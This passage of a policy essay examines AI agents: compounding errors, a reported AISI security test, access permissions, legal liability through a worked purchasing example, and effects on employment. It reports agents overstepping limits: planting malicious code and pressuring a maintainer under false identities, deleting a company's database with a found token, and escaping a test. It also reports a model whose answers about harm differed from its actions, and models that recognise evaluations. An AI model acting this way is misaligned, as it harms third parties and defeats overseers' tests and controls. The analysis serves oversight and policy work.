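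The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, but errors often cluster. Suppose one job in a hundred involves a file format that the agent misreads at every step, and the agent handles all the other jobs perfectly. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99 jobs in 100. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, which suggests some clustering of this kind.

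When failures cluster, fewer jobs fail, but the failures repeatedly affect the same people, such as the patients of a clinic that uses an old form. Clustering also makes a gap in testing more serious. If the troublesome format appears in one file in a thousand, a trial of 500 files has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and in that case the buyer would see a perfect record.

Agents check their work. When a program won't run, a coding agent reads the error message and tries again. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of hundred-step jobs instead of 37%.

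Mistakes in some steps, such as sending an email, making a payment or submitting a form, can't be repaired. If five of the hundred steps are like this, self-correction helps only with the other 95, so the chance of completing the whole job correctly is 0.999⁹⁵ × 0.99⁵, or 86%. The five irreversible steps cause about a third of the remaining failures. Asking a person to approve just those five would be a sensible use of their time, though the official with fifty agents would still have a long queue of approvals.

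An agent that corrects itself by looking for another way round an obstacle is more likely to finish its task, but also more likely to try something its operator would have ruled out. If each new attempt independently carries a 1% chance of going beyond the task, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 63%. Persistence raises the agent's score on a test of whether it finishes, so evaluators will miss this risk unless they also check how it finished.

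### The security test that went outside its task

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned this in July 2026. The 19 unsanctioned actions it found all came from a single exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by giving seven models a security challenge, such as finding protected data, in 122 total runs. They left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

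In ten runs, an agent acted outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the challenge, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

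By the standards of most AI policy, this was a known task. Staff had set the goal and target in advance and chosen the conditions. But they had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe, wrongly, that the intended task had no solution. That explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent also went outside the task in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

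In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reported a replay of the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarised the original run up to just before the harmful submission, as agents do to keep track of long jobs. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue from there, with a simulator replying in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the plan.

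After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still went ahead in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models often went ahead in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. For some models, the gap between their answers and their actions was narrower when the researchers reworded the question.

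This is the study's most useful result for regulators, because sandbox applications and purchasing questionnaires consist mostly of questions about what a product will do. Mythos 5 could have answered those questions well and still behaved badly when doing the work.

To see whether the July episode was a one-off, the researchers also generated 100 varied, simulated scenarios in which a model had a security challenge with a stated target. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not doing so.

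| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
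| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models scored much better after Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its score of 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might have done worse with an easier opportunity.

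The newest models are no easier to test. Anthropic's reviewers judged that Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts they audited, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A government that relies on testing agents before it buys them needs that estimate more than the percentage of affected transcripts.

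All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity, with safety filters off, and the researchers make no claim about other kinds of work. A benefits agent is not looking for security weaknesses, but it does have a goal, obstacles and an internet connection. In the cases on government websites that Anthropic reported in October, models worked around much more ordinary restrictions.

### Controlling access instead of listing purposes

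The main reply is that an agent can do only what its connections allow. An agent without an email account can't send email, even if it tries. Regulators who cannot list an agent's purposes could therefore limit its access instead. Osmond and Jego make a similar argument, describing an agent's purpose as strictly bound by its instructions and the tools its developers grant it. They want regulators to look at permissions, the code that runs the agent's loop and technical sandboxing, which isolates software from other systems and is unrelated to a regulator's sandbox.

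The argument answers much of the difficulty. Nobody can write down every route an agent might take through an appeal, but the list of accounts it can open is short, and ordinary software can enforce that list without relying on the agent's judgement. AISI drew the same lesson from July. It is adding finer controls on network access and now expects staff to justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. It also advises that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

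Osmond and Jego count both instructions and permissions as boundaries, but instructions are weaker, because even a persistent agent cannot use a connection that does not exist. Mythos 5 sometimes disregarded a plain prohibition, though the researchers had put it in the agent's working summary, and it might have carried more weight in the original instructions.

Permissions depend on the judgement of the people who set them. In July those people were specialists in AI security, and they had a sensible reason for allowing internet access. AISI had weighed the risk with earlier models and accepted it, but by its own account did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A permission that was safe with one model can become unsafe with its successor, even if nobody changes it.

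Sometimes nobody knows what permissions an agent has. In the four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic found that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. An official who read the documentation for those tests would have recorded that the agents were offline.

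The benefits claimant is in a weaker position than any of these specialists. She sees a request to let an app read and send her email, and she can either agree or do without the app. The developer wrote that request and has a reason to make it broad, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask for more access looks like a bad product.

Broad permissions also create risks in combination. The claimant's agent could read her benefits account, read her email and send email. Each permission is ordinary, but together they let the agent send her medical file to anyone with an email address. If an agent can read from *r* places and write to *w* places, information can travel by *r* × *w* routes. With five sources and four destinations, nine permissions create 20 routes. A fifth destination adds five more, although the person who approves it sees only one request.

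Giving an agent one permission can give it others. Many websites send password resets by email, so software that can read a person's inbox could get into many of that person's other accounts. Permission to submit forms on the open web covers every form on it, including one for tips about murders in Philadelphia. Many sites also can't distinguish an agent from the person whose login it uses, a problem that new standards for agent identity are meant to solve.

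Regulators could limit combinations of permissions instead of single ones. For example, they might rule that software able to read health records can send files only to addresses on a fixed list. The rule would apply to both agents and ordinary programs, and nobody would have to state a purpose. An inspector could check it in an afternoon by trying to send a file to an address that isn't on the list. The rule would have kept the claimant's medical file out of a letter to her member of parliament. It would also have stopped the software from sending the file to the lawyer she hired a month later until somebody added the lawyer's address. Staff who have to add addresses often will ask for a longer list.

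Access limits can't settle whether an agent should do what it has permission to do. A system that decides benefit claims needs the power to refuse them, and it could keep refusing the wrong people without opening any file it shouldn't. The interview agent ranked applicants using CVs it was supposed to read. To judge either system, an inspector has to ask what it is used for and whom it affects, which the AI Act's risk levels are designed to establish.

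The risk levels therefore remain useful for decisions about people, provided that inspectors can apply them to what an agent did as well as to what its developer wrote beforehand. To do that, inspectors need a record of the agent's actions. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but that requirement doesn't cover a scheduling agent that nobody classed as high-risk, so the company might have no record that the agent ever ranked anyone.

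## The assumption that someone can be held to account

National AI strategies assume that someone can be held to account for what an AI system does. Canada's promise to keep people in charge of meaningful decisions depends on an official who can give reasons for a refusal, and the EU's AI Act depends on a developer or deployer whom a regulator can fine. But a company that keeps no record of what its agent did can't explain the agent's actions to the people they affected. And when an agent loses someone money, everyone involved may be easy to find and still have no duty to pay.

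### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. In the benefits appeal, the welfare office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office must give reasons for stopping the payments, and the tribunal can order it to resume them.

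Software can't take the actor's place. An agent can explain fluently what it did, but nobody can sue, fine or jail it if the explanation is bad. For example, Anthropic, not its model, was answerable for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

When somebody loses money, a court asks whose act caused the loss (attribution), whether that party should have expected a loss of this kind (foreseeability), and whether it could reasonably have prevented it (control). The party must be a person or an organisation, because a court can order only those to pay. The claimant also needs evidence, and usually bears the loss if they fail on any of these points.

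### Forty thousand hinges

Suppose a joinery with eight employees rents a purchasing agent. The owner connects it to the firm's stock list and bank account, tells it to keep the workshop supplied, and lets it place any order under £10,000 without asking. A software company sells the agent and runs it on its own platform, using a language model from an AI laboratory. The owner also adds a third company's extension from the platform's store to read suppliers' catalogues.

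One week the workshop needs 400 hinges. The supplier sells them in boxes of 100 at £20 a box, so it should order four boxes for £80. But the supplier has just redesigned its catalogue, and the extension now reads a box as a single hinge. The purchasing agent asks for 400 boxes. The supplier's own sales agent offers 5% off if the buyer gives up the right to return the goods. The purchasing agent accepts, pays £7,600 and files the confirmation email. A lorry delivers 40,000 hinges the following week.

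| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Joinery | The spending limit and the choice of extension | The agent could spend £10,000 unasked; the confirmation email was in the inbox |
| Platform | The agent's loop, default settings, logs and store | The firm's usual orders were about £80 |
| Model developer | The model's training | Models sometimes act on bad data; it knew nothing about this firm |
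| Extension maker | How catalogue entries became quantities | Suppliers redesign their catalogues |
| Supplier | Its sales agent's instructions | This customer had never ordered more than a few boxes |

Nobody wanted this order, and any of the five parties could have prevented it. The owner could have set a £500 limit, the platform could have flagged an order nearly a hundred times the usual size, and the supplier could have had its agent query it. Each party can therefore point to the other four, who also failed to prevent it.

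### Whether the order binds the joinery

In the law of agency, an agent is a person with authority to make contracts for someone else. If a human buyer had ordered the hinges, the joinery would have to pay for them, because the supplier could reasonably rely on the buyer's apparent authority. A buyer who exceeded their authority might have to compensate the supplier personally. Software has no legal authority or money of its own, so the joinery would have no buyer to dismiss or sue.

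A court can still treat the order as the joinery's own act, because the joinery set up the software to place orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The act gives some relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software, but not to a firm whose own software makes the mistake.

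English law is less settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement in July 2026 on who pays for AI harms. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement leaves out how AI systems form contracts, which is where the joinery's case begins.

The joinery's best argument is that the order was a mistake. In 1939 an English court refused to enforce a sale of hare skins because the seller had quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, and the buyer must have realised it. A supplier ought likewise to realise that an order for 400 boxes from a customer who usually buys four is probably a mistake, but no employee of the supplier saw this order. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered a similar problem, in which cryptocurrency trading software had made sales at about 250 times the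 market price. The judges asked what the programmers had known, and let the trades stand. On that approach the joinery would lose, unless the supplier had built its sales agent to exploit buyers' errors. But the Singapore programs always gave the same output for the same input, and a court might reason differently about a language model that can negotiate.

A Chinese ruling on a chatbot's promise does not seem to help the joinery. A man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus, insisted that the campus existed and promised to compensate him if it was wrong. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reported that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the AI could not make a legally binding statement of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed the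 January 2026 judgment, so it is final. The ruling protects a company whose chatbot makes a promise outside its job, but the joinery had authorised its agent to buy things, and ordering hinges was part of that job.

### Who might repay the joinery

The joinery probably owes the supplier £7,600, and its next step is to try to recover the money from the companies behind its agent. It has a contract with the platform, and SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that contracts will settle most cases. That puts a small customer at a disadvantage, because the platform wrote the contract. If its terms limit compensation to one month's fee, the joinery may recover £40. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a business's standard terms, but the joinery would have to go to court to find out whether this one is unreasonable.

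The joinery has no contract with the model developer, so it would have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer owed it a duty of care and carelessly broke it. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general model is unlikely to owe such a duty, because it cannot foresee every use, although A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a developer that keeps releasing updates can acquire one. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This suggests that the joinery has a stronger claim against the platform, which turned a model that writes text into an agent that spends money.

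The extension maker looks the most careless, since its extension misread a catalogue it was built to read. But the hinges injured nobody and damaged nothing, so the loss was purely financial, and English courts rarely award damages in negligence for such a loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the taskforce's statement, covers three further doctrines that bear on the case:

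- An employer answers for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because only a legal person can commit the wrong in the first place.
- Some duties stay with the party that owes them, whoever or whatever does the work. An employer must provide a safe system of work, for example. If the agent had ordered the wrong saw guards and a joiner had lost a finger, the firm would probably have to compensate him however carefully it had chosen the agent.
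- A court can reduce damages if the claimant was careless too. If it held the platform liable for the £7,520 overspend and put a quarter of the blame on the owner for ignoring the confirmation email, the firm would get £5,640.

The taskforce also points to a rule for harms with several causes, which lets a claimant succeed by showing that a defendant materially contributed to the damage. The rule is meant for cases in which no single contribution was necessary. In the hinge case every contribution was necessary, so the joinery can prove causation in the ordinary way, but it has trouble finding someone who owed it a duty to prevent this kind of loss.

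One likely defence is that the customer should have checked. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the judges rejected the argument that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, and treated the summaries as Google's own business activity. The case concerned published statements, so it doesn't decide anything about purchases, but a platform that sells an agent on the promise that nobody needs to watch it would be in a weak position to use this defence.

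The taskforce's statement doesn't bind any court. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the statement, but that some uncertainties still need government action.

### Tablets instead of hinges

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but the person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The joinery could not claim under it, because only natural persons can, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss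 of data that isn't used for work. The directive doesn't cover money spent on unwanted goods, so a private customer left with 40,000 unwanted hinges would have no claim either.

Now suppose the platform sells a household version of the agent. The same extension misreads the strength of a woman's heart tablets, the agent orders a stronger kind, and she ends up in hospital. The software has made the same sort of mistake about units, but she has a strong position:

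| Question | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Whom can she claim from? | The platform, as manufacturer, and the extension maker, if the platform integrated the extension or consented to its integration. Each can be liable for the whole amount |
| How does she get the logs? | Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence |
| What if the platform refuses? | The court presumes that the product was defective |
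| What if the software is too complex to explain? | The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if proof would be excessively difficult and she shows that they are likely |
| Do the platform's terms cap her damages? | No. A contract cannot limit this liability |

The platform can try to rebut each presumption. It can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence likely to appeal to a company whose engineers cannot fully predict what their product will do. But a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The second factor clearly covers an agent that misbehaves because of an extension from the platform's own store. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, so if a volunteer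 wrote the extension, the claimant could pursue only the platform.

The rules also depend on the country and the date. They apply only to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, so older software stays under the old law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, twelve states had draft legislation, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since adopted a law, in October, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, writes that German customers can rely on it for apps and AI systems from 9 December. Finland will not let manufacturers plead that nobody could have discovered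 the defect, but Germany mostly will, so the same tablets could lead to compensation in Helsinki and not in Munich.

A law that the EU abandoned might have helped the joinery more. The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in 2022, covered businesses as well as individuals. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes how it would have kept the need to prove fault but made the proof easier, by letting courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement between governments and formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came shortly after US vice president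 JD Vance had criticised European regulation, but argues that the proposal was already in trouble. Some members of the European Parliament had called it premature and unnecessary.

Since January 2026, the US state of California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, and the joinery would face those arguments.

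### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Philosophers have discussed harms of this kind since Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) recounts it in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Matthias argued that manufacturers answer for defects because they control what their machines do. They lack that control over a machine that behaves in ways they cannot predict, so blaming them is unfair. Society must then ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms. Krook extends the argument to users, who cannot predict how an agent will carry out a request, and adds the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contributed to a harm that no one is clearly to blame.

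Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. Most writers instead treat gaps in accountability as obstacles that better audits or standards could remove. From 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, Nguyen and colleagues identified 20 conditions that make accountability impossible, then turned each one into a question.

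They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program for building agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent, which was posing as a human programmer, wrote and published a personal attack on him. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

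A score of 17 out of 20 is less damning than it sounds, because Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw for its fit with their framework, and some of their conditions make accountability difficult but not impossible. Several would apply to the joinery's loss, which involves a long supply chain and software that acts faster than people can check, yet all five companies have names, addresses and bank accounts. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. For OpenClaw, the most important change would be knowing who runs each agent, and standards for agent identity could help with that.

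Critics reply that talk of a gap is convenient for companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), written by a consultant, discusses Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson's refusal to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa argues that responsibility will fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. His example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April a coding agent there had a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. People had left the token where the agent could read it and had given the token permission to delete.

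The largest incident of the year also supports the critics. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, along with other systems. *Agentic AI: Opportunity, Risk, and the Accountability Gap* (Medsker, 2026), a briefing for policymakers in Virginia, reports that technical reviews traced the failure to how OpenAI had built and overseen the agents. Training had inadvertently rewarded them for cheating and for communicating with one another. But OpenAI took about ten days to connect the break-in to its own models, and the explanation depended on training records that Hugging Face could not have seen.

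Matthias's argument is weak in the hinge case. Nobody could have predicted this particular sequence of catalogue, discount and unread email, but courts mostly ask whether a party should have foreseen the kind of harm. Confusing boxes with single items is among the most common purchasing mistakes, and anyone who builds software to buy things should expect it. The machine's unpredictability might excuse the model developer, but hardly the platform.

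The critics are right about the joinery, but it can't work out from their principle whom to sue. Under Brinsa's test, the owner granted the authority, while the platform designed most of the instructions and controls the evidence. The extension maker did none of these things, although the trouble began with its mistake. Even when responsibility rests entirely with people, it can be divided among so many that the customer is left with the loss. Hiring an expert to read the logs for a week might cost more than the hinges. The joinery has no affordable way to make the responsible companies pay.

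### What better records could settle

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording, as the agent works, who contributed what to each action. An ordinary log might show that the agent ordered 400 boxes at 10:42. A provenance record would also show that the quantity came from the extension, which version of the extension was running, and whose permission the agent used to pay.

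They then define each party's causal contribution. In simplified form it is

κ = P(loss, given what happened) − P(loss, had this party's decision been removed)

If a party should have foreseen the harm, its share of responsibility is proportional to κ; otherwise its share is zero. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

For the hinges, the first probability is 1, because the loss occurred. The second is about 0 for each of the five parties, because any one of them would almost certainly have prevented the loss by acting sensibly. Every party therefore has a κ of 1, and the formula divides the £7,520 into five equal shares of £1,504. If the model developer could not have foreseen a unit error in a stranger's extension, the other four, including the joinery, pay £1,880 each. Perfect records would establish what happened,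 but they would not show that a careless extension maker deserves more blame than an owner who missed an email. Hu and colleagues leave such judgements to people, who would set weights for legal, moral and professional duties before the agent starts work.

Their experiments support a more modest use. They trained monitors on records of agents at work and tested whether the monitors could predict partway through a task that it would fail. On all four sets of tasks, the monitors did much better than chance. In web browsing, an early return to the home page was a strong warning sign, with a failure risk of 0.86 about a quarter of the way through. A warning before the payment would be more useful to the joinery than a full reconstruction afterwards.

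Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the expense of record-keeping favours rich companies. A two-person firm that writes catalogue extensions would have to produce records that every platform can read. They answer that lack of trust slows the spread of agents more than paperwork does, which may be true but doesn't help the two-person firm. Detailed records also create a privacy risk. A full log of the benefits appeal would contain the claimant's medical file, and the platform that stores the log may be the company she wants to sue. A rule that customers can always obtain their own agent's log would cost little and would help the joinery more than a formula would.

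### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a party is liable for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability already works much this way for defects. Some lawyers want to go further with agents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, argues that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies must ask whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability. Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users who take commonly known risks and for developers whose systems harm the public. American juries may move in the same direction on their own. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that they may take an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

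Proposals often place strict liability on the deployer, which is the joinery in the hinge case. The joinery would still be left with the hinges and would face new risks. If its agent had broken into the supplier's website to find a lower price, the joinery would have to pay for the damage, even though its owner had never heard of an agent doing this. The supplier would benefit greatly because it would no longer have to prove that anyone had been careless. Strict liability for deployers is therefore a good rule for protecting strangers from agents, but it treats small businesses that use agents poorly. A large deployer can test its agents or bargain with the platform, while a joinery can do little except stop using the agent. If the damage came to £500,000, an eight-person firm would go bankrupt and the supplier would still not get its money.

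Making the platform strictly liable would put the cost on the company best able to add a warning for unusual orders. The platform would pass that cost on, and the price of insurance gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose the law required platforms to insure against such losses, and 10,000 small firms each placed 1,000 orders a year through agents. If one order in 20,000 went as badly as the hinges, the 500 bad orders a year would cost £3.76 million, or £376 per firm. An insurer that kept 30% of premiums for expenses and profit would charge about £537 per firm. Many small businesses would pay that for an agent that did a clerk's work, but the figure depends on an error rate that nobody has measured, and insurers charge more when a risk is uncertain.

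Insurers also depend on losses being mostly independent, as house fires are. Agents that share a model or an extension tend to fail together. If one bad update to the catalogue extension caused losses at a tenth of those firms on the same night, the insurer would face 1,000 claims totalling £7.52 million, twice what it expected to pay in a year. It would want to limit how many customers relied on any one extension, and might refuse to cover some agents, so that insurers would decide which agents small firms could use.

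Unlike the other repairs, compulsory insurance can cover harm by people whom nobody can find. Britain's motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The EU's product liability directive already lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded by taxpayers, for cases in which no liable company exists or can pay. A similar fund for agents could compensate people attacked by an agent whose operator is anonymous. Platforms that identify their customers would then pay for damage done by people who avoid such platforms.

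## The assumption that AI assists workers rather than replaces them

The joinery's AI purchasing agent does work that an office clerk would otherwise do. Most national AI strategies assume that such a clerk will keep her job and get more done, and ministers have planned courses, retraining schemes and research units on that basis. Whether she keeps her job depends on how much of it the agent takes over and whether cheaper paperwork brings the joinery more customers.

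### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo analyse a job as a bundle of tasks. Technology can take over some tasks, raise output in others, or create new ones. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses this approach to model the United States in 2030. It sorts a nurse's tasks, for example, into those AI leaves alone, those it augments, those it automates and the new ones it creates.

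Take a charity that helps people appeal against benefit decisions, and suppose each appeal involves ten tasks of equal length. An agent takes over six of them: requesting records, searching rulings, drafting the appeal, filling in the form, submitting it and chasing the office. The adviser still interviews the claimant, chooses the grounds, prepares her for the hearing and argues the case. If *s* is the share of tasks that the agent takes over and *Q* is the number of appeals compared with before, then

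employment compared with before = (1 − *s*) × *Q*

With *s* at 0.6, each appeal needs 40% of the former labour, so employment stays level only if *Q* reaches 2.5. A charity whose ten advisers handled 1,000 appeals a year would need 2,500 appeals to keep them all busy. If the number of appeals stayed the same, it would need four advisers. To keep all ten, the charity would need five times the old caseload if the agent took over eight tasks, and ten times if it took over nine.

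New tasks reduce how much the caseload must grow to keep total labour the same. If advisers also had to check what the agent sent and correct mistakes in the welfare office's file, and each task took as long as one of the original ten, an appeal would need 60% of the former labour. The caseload would then have to grow by two thirds.

Many people never appeal because they can't get help, so the charity might well find 2,500 claimants. But its help is free and a council grant funds it, so the council will decide whether cheaper appeals lead to more appeals or a smaller grant. A law firm would instead have to attract more clients by cutting its prices. Suppose it charges £1,000 for the same work and staff time makes up half of that. If the agent removes 60% of the staff time and costs almost nothing to run, the firm can cut its price to £700. To keep all its staff, it would need that 30% discount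 to bring in two and a half times as many clients. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payrolls, that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

AI that only assists workers can still reduce the number of jobs. If it took over none of the ten tasks but halved the time each one takes, the charity would have to double its caseload to keep all its staff. A promise that AI will augment advisers' work is therefore little guide to how many advisers will keep their jobs.

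### Courses, pilots and research units

Britain's free AI courses can take as little as 20 minutes. They cover drafting text, creating content and completing administrative tasks, according to Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's new AI and Future of Work Unit*, and people who finish the programme get a virtual badge. The courses are part of a £27 million scheme, which amounts to at most £2.70 for each of the ten million workers the government hopes to reach by 2030.

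The American approach puts more weight on retraining. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*, Deputy Labor Secretary Sonderling wrote that he wanted workers to embrace AI "as a tool". He thought the main difficulty would be the speed of change, more than job loss, and promised pilot programs to retrain people quickly. The Department of Labor encouraged the use of existing federal training money for AI skills, then issued a framework for teaching AI literacy in February 2026.

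Both governments have also set up bodies to find out how AI is affecting workers. Sonderling planned to open an AI Workforce Hub in January, but in late April FedScoop (2026) reported that officials still expected to unveil it in "the coming months". The US Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* now lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data, including Walmart, Microsoft, OpenAI and several recruitment companies. The list doesn't include any trade unions or ADP, the payroll company whose records underlie the best evidence on young workers.

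Britain moved sooner. In January, Markson's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026) reported that the unit's advisers included Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect. In June, ministers folded the unit into a new institute under the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). More than 20 companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have promised to cooperate. The institute advises but does not set policy.

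Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, complained in February that ministers did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI displaces workers faster than new jobs appear (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2026). The institute's remit includes modelling a range of scenarios, so it could now run that test. Nobody has committed to a particular response if the result is bad.

Andrew Western, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions in November, wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). That is a fair description of dismissals, but the evidence on recruitment is more worrying.

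### Collaborating or delegating

Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user learns, refines the work or asks for feedback. In its September 2025 *Economic Index* report, Anthropic found that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. By November, Anthropic reported, augmentation was ahead again on Claude.ai, its chat service, with 52% of conversations against 45% for automation. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts augmentation at 53% for February 2026. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software mostly use it for automation.

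Chat makes up a shrinking share of AI use. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chats and its Cowork assistant with Claude Code, its coding agent, which people also use for other work. The model had more freedom to make its own decisions in Claude Code, by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 5. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Most of the difference remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. An employer can therefore move staff from collaborating with AI to delegating to it by giving them a different program, without waiting for a better model.

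The index's categories describe how people use Claude in conversations, which is a poor guide to who keeps or loses work. An editor who spends 13 rounds on an article with a chatbot counts as augmented, even if she used to pay a freelancer to write it. A translator who hands over a whole document and then checks the result counts as automating, even if she keeps all her clients.

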